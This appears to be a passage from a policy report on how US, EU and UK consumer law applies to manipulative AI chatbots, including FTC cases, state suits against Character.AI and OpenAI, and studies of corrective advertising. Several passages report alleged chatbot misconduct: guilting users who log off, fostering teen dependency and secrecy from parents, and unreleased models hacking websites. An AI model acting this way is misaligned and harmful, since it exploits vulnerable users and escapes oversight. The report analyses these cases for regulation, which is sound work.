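The European off switch for AI companions is still only a proposal, so regulators have had to rely on older laws. As early as 2024, Atleson, a lawyer at the FTC, wrote in *Succor Borne Every Minute* that a chatbot shouldn't plead not to be turned off, as HAL 9000 does in the film *2001*. The FTC's AI cases since then have mostly been about what companies claim for their AI in advertisements, and none has been about this kind of behavior. State attorneys general have gone further and sued over what chatbots say to people, but no court seems to have decided any of those suits yet.

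### Two warnings from FTC staff

In May 2023, FTC staff issued the first warning, writing that companies were interested in chatbots partly because people trust chatbots more than they should. A machine seems impartial, and one that says "I" and uses emojis can seem to be on the user's side. The staff said manipulation can be deceptive or unfair when it causes people to act "contrary to their intended goals". They were also concerned about companies steering people in harmful ways, intentionally or not.

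In the post, Atleson applied this to companion chatbots, telling companies not to exploit people's attachment by getting them to pay for more services or steering them to affiliated businesses. The voice plan offered to the bereaved woman fits that description almost exactly.

Neither post bound the Commission, since staff posts give only the staff's views. The FTC doesn't seem to have formally withdrawn them, but its leadership has changed. Atleson also pointed to a proposed rule that would make subscriptions easier to cancel. The FTC adopted that rule, a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, and the agency started again in March 2026 by asking for public comments. In its July 2026 proposal on steering, the FTC shares the staff's worry about hidden aims, but that proposal is not final either.

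### A robot lawyer and other advertising claims

The FTC announced its first group of AI cases, Operation AI Comply, in September 2024. Three of the five cases were against businesses that promised buyers that AI would help them earn an easy income from online shops. The other two were against Rytr, which sold a writing tool, and DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer".

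According to the FTC, DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer or hired lawyers to check the quality of its work. This was an ordinary substantiation case, and the FTC didn't have to prove that any particular legal letter was bad. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, to tell past subscribers about the service's limits, and to stop comparing the service to a lawyer unless it has evidence. The FTC finalized the order in February 2025, after Andrew Ferguson became chairman, so this kind of case has survived a change of administration.

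The Workado case was similar. The company gave an inflated accuracy figure for its detector of AI-written text and claimed to have developed it using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia. Mufarrige explains that, according to the FTC, the model behind it could effectively classify only academic writing. Workado settled in 2025 without paying anything.

In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which sold "conversational AI" that it said could replace human customer service staff. The FTC alleged that buyers, many of them small businesses, never made the profits Air AI had promised or recovered what they had paid. The case was about how Air AI sold the product, not how the product talked to customers. In March 2026 Mufarrige still described the case as allegations.

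Mufarrige also counts Cleo AI among the agency's AI cases, although AI had little to do with the complaint. Cleo offers cash advances through an app. The FTC alleged that Cleo misled people about how much they could borrow and how quickly, and made it hard to cancel. In March 2025, the company agreed to pay $17 million, far more than DoNotPay did.

One of these cases concerned a service called "Active Listening", sold by Cox Media Group and two marketing firms. They told small businesses that AI could pick up people's conversations through their smart devices and use them to target advertisements, and that the people had agreed to this. According to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, the FTC alleged that the service couldn't do this and consisted of email lists resold from data brokers, which included data collected without consent. The three companies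 agreed to pay about $930,000 in total, and the FTC announced the final orders in August 2026.

These cases are attractive to regulators because most of the evidence is in documents. The claim is on a website and any test results are in the company's files, so nobody has to read the AI's conversations with users. But the orders also have little effect on those conversations. DoNotPay could call itself a "document helper" and keep producing the same letters, much as the health shop could call its assistant "Ask Daisy".

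### Why the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr

Rytr was the only company in Operation AI Comply that the FTC accused over its system's output. Its writing tool had a feature that could turn a few typed words into a detailed customer review, with specifics unrelated to those words. The FTC alleged that some subscribers had used it to produce thousands of reviews.

The FTC argued that Rytr had given other people the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive shoppers, an old legal theory used against suppliers who equip others to commit fraud. It also argued that producing large numbers of reviews without regard for accuracy was unfair. Rytr settled and agreed to stop selling any service for writing reviews. Ferguson and another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

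In December 2025 the FTC, now under Ferguson, set the order aside because, according to Mufarrige, the complaint had not alleged that Rytr's product was inherently deceptive, that Rytr supplied deceptive marketing materials, or that it knew or had reason to know that any particular customer would use the tool to break the law. On unfairness, he says, the complaint alleged too few facts to show that injury was likely and did not account for AI's "obvious countervailing benefits".

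The first set of reasons seems reasonable, but it offers little protection to a company whose assistant misleads its own users. Rytr's customers decided whether to publish the reviews, and some may have used them only as drafts. When a tyre company's assistant talks to a driver, the company is making the claim directly. The reasoning on unfairness matters more for cases like an AI companion that makes users feel guilty when they say goodbye, because the present FTC seems inclined to assume that the benefits of AI are large.

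The FTC still takes some interest in manipulative messages. In September 2025 it sued the operator of Sendit, an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, alleging that the app sent users provocative messages that seemed to come from people they knew, then sold them subscriptions to find out who had written them. This tactic resembles the curiosity trick that worked best in the farewell experiment. But the FTC could treat the messages as plain deception because they were fake, and the case does not depend on the app using AI.

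### The FTC's inquiries

In January 2025, a few days before the change of administration, the FTC took the unusual step of announcing that it had referred a complaint against Snap to the Justice Department. The complaint alleged that My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, posed risks to young users. Commissioner Ferguson objected that the case misread Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. The Justice Department does not appear to have filed the complaint.

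Ferguson's FTC has nevertheless investigated companion chatbots. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to answer questions about how they assess and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used Section 6(b) of its founding statute, which allows it to study an industry without accusing anyone. In March 2026 Mufarrige described the study as a way to learn how firms develop these products "without depressing innovation in AI".

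The study does not seem to have produced a public report yet. The FTC's comparable study of social media companies took almost four years, from December 2020 to September 2024. If this one takes as long, the chatbots it covers could be several generations old by the time the report is published.

A second investigation may move faster. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported that the FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, and that the investigation had begun that summer. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) called it a broad investigation into the safety of AI systems. The FTC did not say publicly which conduct it was examining.

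Two weeks later, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cited one unnamed source who said the FTC had sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands of more than 50 pages each. The agency wanted documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and planned to make senior executives testify. The incidents included unreleased models hacking websites.

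None of that is about persuasion. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies said about safety with what they knew. That would be another advertising case, though much bigger than Workado. The demands could still produce useful evidence about how the companies train their chatbots to behave towards users, if the FTC asks for it.

### The states sue over the conversations

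The states had also begun with companies' marketing claims. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a tool for summarising patients' records and advertised an extremely low rate of serious hallucinations. Texas thought the figure was probably wrong. The company agreed to explain how it calculated such figures, and paid no penalty.

Utah went further in June 2025, when it sued Snap under the state's consumer protection law. It accused the company of misleading families about Snapchat's safety, in part because Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, had allegedly told a supposed teenager how to hide the smell of alcohol. The complaint about My AI concerned dangerous advice more than manipulation, and Utah does not seem to have obtained a ruling on it.

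In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to Character Technologies and other AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. A month later Kentucky sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, and its two founders. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls this the first chatbot harm case by a state, though Utah had made overlapping claims about My AI earlier.

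The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company behind Character.AI of two different things. The first, a familiar accusation, is that its marketing was false, because it called child safety a "top priority" and presented Character.AI as harmless entertainment while its chatbots had sexual conversations with children and encouraged self-harm. The second is that the product itself manipulates people. The state alleges that the chatbots offer a fake friendship that takes advantage of children's inability to tell real friends from artificial ones. Some of the characters came from children's programmes such as *Paw Patrol* and *Bluey*, and others called themselves therapists or doctors.

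The state also tries to show that the founders knew the risks. Both had worked on LaMDA, a chatbot that Google decided not to release at the time because of safety concerns. According to Kentucky, they then launched a similar product before finishing the safety work they had endorsed in a paper that February. The state quotes one of them, Noam Shazeer, saying that they wanted to "launch as fast as we can". If the state proves this, the founders would find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen the harm.

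Kentucky asks the court to forbid unfair and deceptive practices in the "creation, design, promotion, and distribution" of Character.AI, according to Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026). An order covering design could change what the chatbots do, while one limited to promotion might change only the website.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, reports that the state accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe although it gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings. The Florida Attorney General also alleges that ChatGPT pretends to care about children to gather their data, and that children have become addicted to it. The suit has ten counts. Florida relies on negligence, product liability and public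 nuisance as well as the state's consumer protection act, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The state could still pursue those other claims if a court decides that consumer law does not cover ChatGPT's conversations.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Iowa accuses ChatGPT of seeming agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people, and Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). If Arizona can prove that this happens often, that would be good evidence of manipulation, because keeping secrets from a parent makes the teenager more dependent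 on the chatbot and leaves nobody to object.

OpenAI replied that it already has safeguards for teenagers and reminds people to take breaks after long use. It also said that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average is reassuring about most teenagers, but the states are worried about the few who spend hours on it, and the average is very weak evidence about them.

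### Which half of these suits is likely to succeed?

False marketing is probably easier to prove. In September 2026 a Texas court ruled partly in the state's favour, without a full trial, in a consumer protection case against TikTok. Texas had accused the company of promising to remove harmful content and filter what minors saw, even though its filter often failed. A similar argument against OpenAI would compare its statements about safety with what ChatGPT did.

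Kentucky is also suing TikTok, under the same consumer protection act that it is using against Character.AI. A judge refused to dismiss claims that features such as infinite scrolling exploit young people's weaknesses, according to State AG Report's *TikTok Can’t Scroll Past Kentucky’s Lawsuit*. The ruling only allows the case to continue. A chatbot company can also argue that its product's replies are protected speech, a defence that is harder to make for a scrolling feed.

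A state could therefore win against OpenAI on the marketing claims without the court deciding whether ChatGPT manipulated anyone. The case may also settle first. Levy notes that Meta agreed in August to pay $18 billion and strengthen protections for children, which ended a trial over social media addiction and settled claims by nearly every state. Such an agreement can change a product much more than a judgment about one misleading slogan, but it gives later regulators no ruling to rely on, and other companies can still argue that their chatbots are different.

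### What Character.AI's bankruptcy changed

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It blamed its high costs and possible liabilities from litigation and "regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that the company and Google had settled suits in January. Several states had been investigating since 2024 and had tried to negotiate terms with the company, but they had not reached agreement when it filed.

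Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company, except those that governments bring to enforce public safety and consumer protection laws. Kentucky can therefore generally keep seeking an order and asking the court to set penalties, but to collect the money it has to join the other creditors. The bankruptcy filing also doesn't automatically protect the two founders.

There may not be much to collect from Character.AI. The company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy with more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. A year earlier, Disney had demanded that Character.AI remove Disney's characters, complaining that some of the chatbots were sexually exploitative.

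Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court which problems a buyer would have to address (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists their requests: proper age checks, limits on open-ended chats with minors, removal of characters that pose as doctors or therapists, and a chance for people to delete their data before any sale. The attorneys general pointed out that the company's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s was voluntary, so a new owner could drop it.

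The chats are probably among the company's most valuable assets because they contain years of users' confessions, which would be useful for training another companion or working out how to sell to those users. By November, 41 states and the District of Columbia were opposing the sale of users' data, according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026).

In early December Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval. It said adults' data would go with the platform but the accounts and data of under-18s would not. This meets part of the states' demands, but the states believe the company recorded many children as adults, and those children's chats could be sold with the adults' data.

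The bankruptcy has given the states some influence over what happens to Character.AI sooner than a trial would have. It has also made Kentucky's case less likely to produce a ruling on manipulation, since a company that is selling everything has little reason to pay lawyers to contest the point.

### Italy and the United Kingdom

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against the Chinese company DeepSeek in June 2025. It suspected that DeepSeek had not warned users clearly enough that its chatbot can make things up, which could be a misleading omission under Italy's version of the UCPD. The case ended around the turn of the year, when DeepSeek made binding commitments to give clearer warnings, including in Italian. The authority did not decide whether the company had broken the law.

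This case is about the reliability of a chatbot's answers, which the FTC's marketing cases mostly do not address. But the remedy was a notice that answers may be wrong, which does not protect anyone from an answer that is accurate but manipulative.

In the United Kingdom, the CMA first used its new powers in November 2025, when it opened cases against eight businesses over practices such as hidden fees and misleading time-limited offers. None of the eight was an AI company, although a chatbot could easily use the same tactics. The Advertising Standards Authority applies its rules to an advertisement whether a person or an AI system made it. The rules therefore cover an AI-generated poster, but it is less clear when a chatbot's reply counts as an advertisement. By early December 2026, neither body seemed to have published a decision about what an AI system said to a customer in conversation.

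### The record in one table

The table covers the main cases above in which a regulator accused a company over an AI product. It leaves out the three online-shop schemes and any inquiries or referrals that have not led to a case.

| Case | Legal theory | What it concerned | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, DoNotPay (2024) | Deception, no evidence | Marketing | Settled, $193,000 |
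| FTC, Rytr (2024) | Means to deceive, unfairness | Output: fake reviews | Settled, then set aside |
| Texas, Pieces (2024) | State consumer law | Marketing | Settled, no payment |
| FTC, Cleo AI (2025) | Deception, ROSCA | Marketing and cancellation | Settled, $17 million |
| FTC, Workado (2025) | Deception, no evidence | Marketing | Settled, no payment |
| FTC, Air AI (2025) | Deception | Marketing | Unresolved in March 2026 |
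| Utah, Snap (2025) | State consumer law | Marketing and harmful advice | No ruling found |
| Italy, DeepSeek (2025) | Misleading omission | Warnings about errors | Binding commitments |
| FTC, "Active Listening" (2026) | Deception | Marketing | Settled, about $930,000 |
| Kentucky, Character.AI (2026) | State consumer and privacy law | Marketing and manipulation | Company bankrupt, no ruling found |
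| Florida, OpenAI (2026) | State consumer law, negligence and others | Marketing and manipulation | No ruling found |
| Eight states, OpenAI (2026) | State consumer law | Marketing and manipulation | Filed in October |

Three of the twelve cases (counting the eight October suits as one) concerned manipulation by the AI system itself. States brought all three in 2026. At least seven of the twelve ended in a settlement or commitments, including the Rytr order that the FTC later cancelled. None of the twelve appears to have ended with a court deciding whether the company broke the law.

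## Has enforcing advertising law reduced deception and harm?

The AI cases are too recent to show whether enforcement changes how chatbots treat people. Older cases about cereal, mouthwash and cigarettes provide better but limited evidence. They suggest that an FTC case can hurt a company and cut sales of a product that relied on a false claim. But false beliefs tend to outlast the advertisements that created them, and a company can gain more from deception than it loses when regulators catch it.

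### What an FTC complaint does to a company

Sceptics long considered the FTC weak because it usually only ordered false advertisers to stop. The economist Sam Peltzman tested this view in a 1980 working paper, published in 1981, using cases from before a 1975 law widened the FTC's powers. The Cato Institute's *New Light on New-Issue Regulation*, a 1982 set of research summaries, describes the results.

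A company's share price fell by 3.1% on average from a month before the FTC filed a complaint against it to a month after. Peltzman called the size and speed of the fall "amazing", because investors seemed to expect the complaint to wipe out the value of the brand's past advertising. In eighteen cases decided after 1969, companies generally advertised more before the complaint and less after it.

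The effects on sales were much weaker. After the FTC acted against toothpaste makers in 1961, there was little evidence that the affected brands grew more slowly than the others. Pepsodent won its case but still lost market share, so the accusation may have mattered more than the verdict. Peltzman found strong but temporary effects on customer loyalty for several juices and a margarine.

A falling share price reflects the losses investors expect and doesn't measure any benefit to customers. The fall in advertising is also hard to interpret, because the FTC is probably more likely to notice a company during a big campaign, and spending usually drops afterwards whether or not a regulator objects.

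### Four products that dropped a health claim

*Demand for "Healthy" Products* (Rao and Wang, 2015) used much better data, from a panel of at least 40,000 American households that recorded their purchases. It covered four products whose makers settled with the FTC between 2008 and 2010. Kellogg had advertised that Frosted Mini-Wheats improved children's attentiveness by nearly 20%. Dannon had claimed that its Activia yogurt relieved irregularity and that its DanActive drink helped people avoid colds and flu. The makers of Airborne, a supplement, had offered "guaranteed" protection against colds.

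After the settlements, each product's monthly revenue fell 12% to 67% from its earlier peak, or $0.4 million to $3.8 million. Rao and Wang compared each product with one that shoppers were unlikely to treat as a substitute, such as hot oats for Mini-Wheats, and found no similar drop in the comparison products. The fall for Mini-Wheats was steepest among households that had never bought the cereal before the false claim appeared, while earlier buyers mostly kept buying it.

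The main weakness is that each settlement made the news. Rao and Wang can't tell whether people stopped buying because the claim was gone or because they read that it was false, so a settlement without news coverage might achieve much less. Kellogg's two offending television commercials had ended before the settlement, though the claim was still on boxes in January 2009. Some of the decline may have come from the end of the campaign, and measuring from the peak makes any decline look larger. The four products were also unusual. Rao and Wang chose them from 135 FTC cases about health claims and left out 54 that involved internet scams or products sold only online.

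Even with these problems, this is fairly good evidence that false claims sell products and that ending them reduces the sales. It gives less reason to think that enforcement deters companies from making such claims. By a rough estimate, the claim earned Kellogg $105 million in extra revenue, and the company later settled a class action for $4 million. The extra profit would have been smaller than the revenue, but the gap is very large. Dannon also made its claim about Activia for nearly five years before it settled.

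Lower sales of one product don't necessarily mean customers are better off. Rao later studied an FTC shutdown of fake news sites that advertised products such as diet remedies. According to Chicago Booth Review's *When Marketers Fudge Facts, Consumers Are Taken In*, traffic then rose at other sites containing words such as "acai" and "cleanse", and so did transactions at ordinary shops such as Amazon. People who moved to Amazon probably benefited, but those who went to another cleanse site may have found another dubious seller.

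Enforcement could make the remaining lies more effective. *False advertising*, a theoretical paper, shows that tougher penalties reduce the number of false advertisements but make buyers more willing to believe the ones that are left. Under some conditions, buyers end up worse off. The same could happen with AI assistants if people assumed regulators had already dealt with the dishonest ones.

### Listerine's $10 million correction

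Ordering a company to stop making a false claim does not correct the beliefs of people who already accept it. Listerine's makers began advertising it directly to the public as a cold remedy in 1921. The FTC filed a complaint in 1972, and in 1975 it ordered the manufacturer, Warner-Lambert, to drop the claim and correct it in future advertisements.

In *Warner-Lambert Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1977), the D.C. Circuit upheld most of that order. The court approved a two-part test: whether the advertisements played a substantial role in creating or reinforcing a false belief, and whether that belief would linger after they stopped. The court remarked that companies everywhere might be wasting their advertising budgets if the answer to both questions were not yes.

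Until Listerine's maker had spent $10 million on advertising, about a year's budget, every advertisement for the mouthwash had to state that it "will not help prevent colds or sore throats or lessen their severity". The FTC set an amount of money rather than a period of time so that the company could not just stop advertising until the order expired. The court deleted the opening words "Contrary to prior advertising" because they were not needed to attract attention and might humiliate the company. Judge Robb, dissenting in part, objected that the order attached a disclaimer to truthful advertisements about fresh breath. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Time's *Corrective ads for Listerine*.

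The corrections reduced belief in Listerine's cold claims, but only modestly. Armstrong, Gurol and Russ summarise two public surveys in *A Comparison of the Listerine Corrective Advertisement with Specially Designed Corrective Messages*. One used a combined score for how strongly people believed the claims and how prominent the claims were in their minds, which fell by 21% after 18 months of corrections. The other found that belief had fallen by 11% and prominence by 6%. According to the website Shaping Tomorrow's World, more than half of consumers still gave Listerine's supposed medicinal effects as a key reason for buying it.

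The campaign was national, so the researchers had no comparable group without exposure to it. They could not separate the effect of the correction from the effects of ending the cold claims or of the news coverage.

Armstrong and his colleagues also showed the real corrective commercial to people in a laboratory, where the combined score fell from 8.1 to 3.1, a drop of about 60%. The laboratory audience had to watch the whole commercial. Viewers at home had already seen the advertisement many times, and most of them probably weren't listening to the one sentence that contained the correction.

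The correction did little damage to Warner-Lambert's reputation. Armstrong, Franke and Russ (1982), in *The Effects of Corrective Advertising on Company Image*, found a small but statistically significant drop over four rounds of telephone surveys.

Gupta reviews the wider research in *Correcting Corrective Advertising* (2023) and thinks it mostly supports corrective advertising as a remedy. In a 2015 study of prescription drug advertisements, for example, people who also saw a correction believed the false claim less. Yet the FTC has required corrective advertising only a few times since the Listerine case. Gupta thinks the main reason is the work involved, since the agency has to choose the wording, medium, budget and duration for each company, and then check that the company complies.

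### Eighteen years to correct the tobacco companies

Delay is probably the greatest weakness of court-ordered corrections. The Justice Department sued the major tobacco companies in 1999 for misleading the public about smoking. A judge ordered them to publish corrections in 2006, but the companies appealed repeatedly, and the first advertisements did not appear until November 2017, according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*. The order called for full-page newspaper advertisements and prime-time television spots, but by then part of the audience had moved to other media, a problem that *Prevalence and Characteristics of Twitter Posts About Court-Ordered, Tobacco-Related Corrective Statements* also raises.

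*A Longitudinal Assessment of Corrective Advertising* (Berry, Burton and colleagues) followed 470 smokers and non-smokers during the campaign. The corrections did not change what either group believed about smoking. However, the sample was not random, and most people had presumably heard by 2017 that cigarettes were dangerous, so there were few false beliefs left to correct. The result is therefore weak evidence against prompt corrections, though much stronger evidence against delaying them by 18 years.

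### When advertisers move elsewhere

A ban stops advertising before it can create beliefs that need correcting. Since 1980 Quebec has prohibited commercial advertising aimed at children under 13, roughly what the FTC attempted and abandoned in the United States. The economists Tirtha Dhar and Kathy Baylis studied the ban's effect on fast-food consumption between 1984 and 1992 by comparing French-speaking households with English-speaking ones, which the ban was less likely to affect, probably because their children could watch television from outside the province. They concluded that the ban reduced consumption, according to a University of Illinois news release.

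French-speaking and English-speaking families differ in more than the television they watch. If their eating habits were already diverging for some other reason, the comparison could make that look like an effect of the ban. Baylis thought a ban covering the whole media market would work best in the United States.

The economists Henry Saffer and Frank Chaloupka compared 22 rich countries between 1970 and 1992 and found that comprehensive bans on tobacco advertising reduced smoking, while limited bans had little or no effect. This is probably because a company barred from television can spend the same money on posters, sponsorship or shop displays. The main doubt about this finding is that countries with comprehensive bans may also have been turning against smoking in other ways.

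Voluntary restrictions leave similar gaps. The Coalition québécoise sur la problématique du poids, a Quebec campaign group, complains that the Canadian food industry's code on advertising to children exempts packaging, displays and sponsorship, and lets companies keep using cartoon characters they created. If a law banned sponsored recommendations only in shopping assistants, advertisers would probably move their spending to general-purpose assistants and companion chatbots, where users might be less suspicious.

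Restricting advertising can also do harm. Rao and Wang cite research by Ippolito and Mathios, who found that more people bought healthier food after the United States lifted a ban on advertising health benefits. A critic on the Cato Institute's website argues that the FTC's rules on cigarette advertising reduced useful information and competition between manufacturers. Both arguments apply better to truthful claims that buyers can use than to a chatbot that makes a child feel guilty about logging off.

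### Do warnings and self-regulation work?

The FTC brings few formal cases. Gupta counts about forty on advertising and marketing in 2022, while the Better Business Bureau's advertising programmes reviewed 261. Most advertisers will therefore never face an FTC order, and the law depends heavily on warning letters and industry bodies.

There is little evidence that industry self-regulation works. The National Advertising Division handled 149 cases in 2021 and referred 60% fewer to the FTC than in the year before. Gupta, who views the system favourably, writes that companies rarely refuse to cooperate. But referral numbers do not measure compliance very well. A company may agree to withdraw one claim and then publish a similar one, and referrals can fall because the year's disputes were easier to settle.

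The FTC's warning letters raise the same difficulty. In September 2021, for example, it sent demands to ten companies it suspected of making diabetes claims without scientific evidence. To measure the effect of such letters, someone would need to check the recipients' advertisements several months later and compare them with those of similar companies that had received no letter. The European check on influencers at least measured what people posted, but it could not show whether any particular warning had helped.

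### Why a false claim can still pay

A senior FTC official, quoted by Gupta, said that the agency had returned more than $11 billion to consumers in four years through one section of the FTC Act. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that this section allows courts to order companies to stop breaking the law, but not to order refunds.

The FTC still has a slower route to refunds under a 1975 amendment. For an ordinary Section 5 violation, it must first obtain a final order against the company in its own proceedings, then show in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The 2026 TurboTax ruling may obstruct this route too, because the court held that the agency's own judge cannot hear deceptive advertising claims. If other courts agree, the FTC may be unable to obtain the required order unless the company consents.

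A first violation of Section 5 alone carries no civil penalty, so the FTC usually has to wait until a company breaks an order before seeking one. STP, which sold motor oil products, paid $888,000 in 1995 for breaking a 1976 order.

European and British regulators can threaten much more:

| Law | Fine for a first violation | Refunds or compensation |
|---|---|---|
| US, Section 5 alone | None | Slow, and usually after a separate FTC order |
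| EU, UCPD | Set by each country. In coordinated cross-border cases, the maximum must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned | Consumers can claim under national law |
| UK, Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Up to £300,000 or 10% of global turnover, whichever is higher | The CMA can order them without going to court |

Suppose an AI company has worldwide sales of $2 billion, including $100 million in the European countries affected by a case. The UK could fine it up to $200 million. The European countries would have to set their maximum fine at $4 million or more. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would raise that figure to $120 million, or 6% of worldwide sales, in some widespread cases. The FTC could not fine the company for a first violation of Section 5 alone.

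The prospect of a large fine should make companies more careful, but setting a high maximum fine in a statute is not evidence that it does. The CMA's new powers are too recent to have produced such evidence. Companies will also give less weight to a fine they expect to face many years later, if at all.

Writing rules for a whole industry is often no quicker than suing one company at a time. Yandle's *The Cost of Getting Nowhere at the FTC* describes a proposed rule on advertising for over-the-counter medicines. The FTC worked on the rule for more than five years, spending 19,058 staff hours up to 1979 alone, then unanimously rejected it in 1981.

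### One order, millions of conversations

The evidence from older advertising applies best to false factual claims, such as the health shop's claim that its capsules lower blood pressure. It applies much less well to emotional pressure, because none of these studies tested whether an order can stop a company from using guilt, flattery or a well-timed offer to a grieving customer.

An order could nevertheless change an AI system much faster than it could change a sales force or a supermarket shelf. Old Mini-Wheats boxes could remain on sale after the television campaign ended, but once the tyre assistant's operator removed its six-tyre limit, every later conversation would draw on the wider range. In the book experiment, people chose far fewer sponsored books when the assistant described them neutrally. An order requiring neutral instructions for a popular assistant might therefore affect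 millions of choices within days, at least where the company runs the system itself. It would not reach copies that others had already downloaded.

AI operators could also make corrections more effective. Warner-Lambert had to address the whole country because it did not know who believed that Listerine prevented colds. An AI operator that keeps its chat records can find the customers who received a false claim and correct it in the same chat. The FTC required something similar in a 2021 settlement with companies that had sold worthless calling plans to prisoners' families. The companies had to email customers and post corrections on their websites for two years. Customers would be more likely to notice a direct message than a sentence in a Listerine commercial, but nobody knows whether they would believe a correction from the assistant that misled them.

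AI systems can be changed quickly, which makes an order effective but also easy to escape. Listerine's formula never changed, and its makers repeated much the same claim for decades, so the FTC could write an order around a single sentence. An AI company may replace its model several times a year. If a regulator forbids the health shop's assistant from saying that the capsules lower blood pressure, the assistant might say after the next update that customers "often see better readings". If the company trains the system to increase sales, the training will tend to favour persuasive wording that the order doesn't cover, even if nobody at the company is trying to evade it.

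The FTC objected to commercials for Geritol, an iron supplement, because they implied that tiredness usually comes from a lack of iron. It issued a modified order in November 1967. *United States v. J B Williams Company Inc* records that the agency held a compliance hearing the following year, watched the new commercials and concluded that they still gave the misleading impression. The government and the company were still in court in 1974, more than six years after the order, and an AI company could replace its assistant many times in that period.

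The FTC can respond with broader orders. In the Listerine case, the D.C. Circuit quoted the Supreme Court's view that the agency must be able "effectively to close all roads to the prohibited goal". The order against the health shop could therefore cover any claim that its products treat disease, however the assistant words the claim, and require the shop to test each new version of the assistant before customers use it. The FTC could also forbid the tyre assistant's operator from training or instructing any version to favour paying manufacturers without telling users.

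A broad order must still be reasonably related to the violation, and a court can cut any part it considers excessive, as one did when the FTC demanded two clinical trials from POM. The order must also be clear enough for the company to know what it forbids. An order not to reward a model for selling sponsored tyres is fairly clear, since the company controls the reward and can change it, but an order simply not to manipulate anyone would be much harder to obey or enforce.

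## Which AI persuasion falls outside advertising law?

A court can order the tyre assistant's operator to stop favouring paying manufacturers because the operator is a business and tyres are a product. If the assistant instead urged drivers to vote for a party that promised to mend the roads, the FTC might have no case, even if it misled them. The FTC Act and the UCPD cover only commercial conduct. The First Amendment also limits the power of Congress and the states to pass a wider law.

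### Five cases, from tyres to politics

Section 5 applies to acts or practices "in or affecting commerce", even if nobody has bought anything. But the FTC needs a person or business to sue, and the FTC Act's definition of a corporation excludes most genuine non-profit organisations. The UCPD applies to traders, meaning those acting in the course of a business, when their practices are directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. Services and digital content count as products.

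| What the AI system does | Does Section 5 apply? | Does the UCPD apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a product because a seller paid | Yes | Yes |
| Discourages a paying subscriber from leaving | Yes | Yes |
| Flatters people to prolong their use of a free service | Usually | Usually |
| Argues for a political party | Not if the party runs it | Not if the party runs it |
| Persuades people for an aim of its own that no company chose | Rarely | Rarely |

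"Yes" means that the law applies, whether or not the company has broken it. The paid recommendation and the subscription are simple cases because each has a seller and a product.

A free chatbot can be commercial too. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle FTC charges that it had misled users about their privacy, although those users paid nothing for the service. A company that flatters people so that they see more advertisements or share more data is doing business with them. ICLE notes that AI providers don't typically qualify for the non-profit exemption. But a hobbyist who gives away a flattering companion, shows no advertisements and collects no data is probably outside both laws, even if the companion does as much harm as a commercial one.

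A political party that runs its own chatbot isn't selling a product. Campaign law may require the party to say who paid for its messages, and since October 2025 an EU regulation has required labels on paid political advertisements and limited how advertisers target them. Neither requires the party to have evidence for what the chatbot tells voters. In Britain, the advertising industry's own code exempts advertisements whose main purpose is to influence voters.

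If a commercial assistant secretly favours a party, the FTC could act against the concealment or against a hidden payment from the party, but it would have no power to judge the assistant's arguments. The FTC had roughly this situation in mind in its theory of steering.

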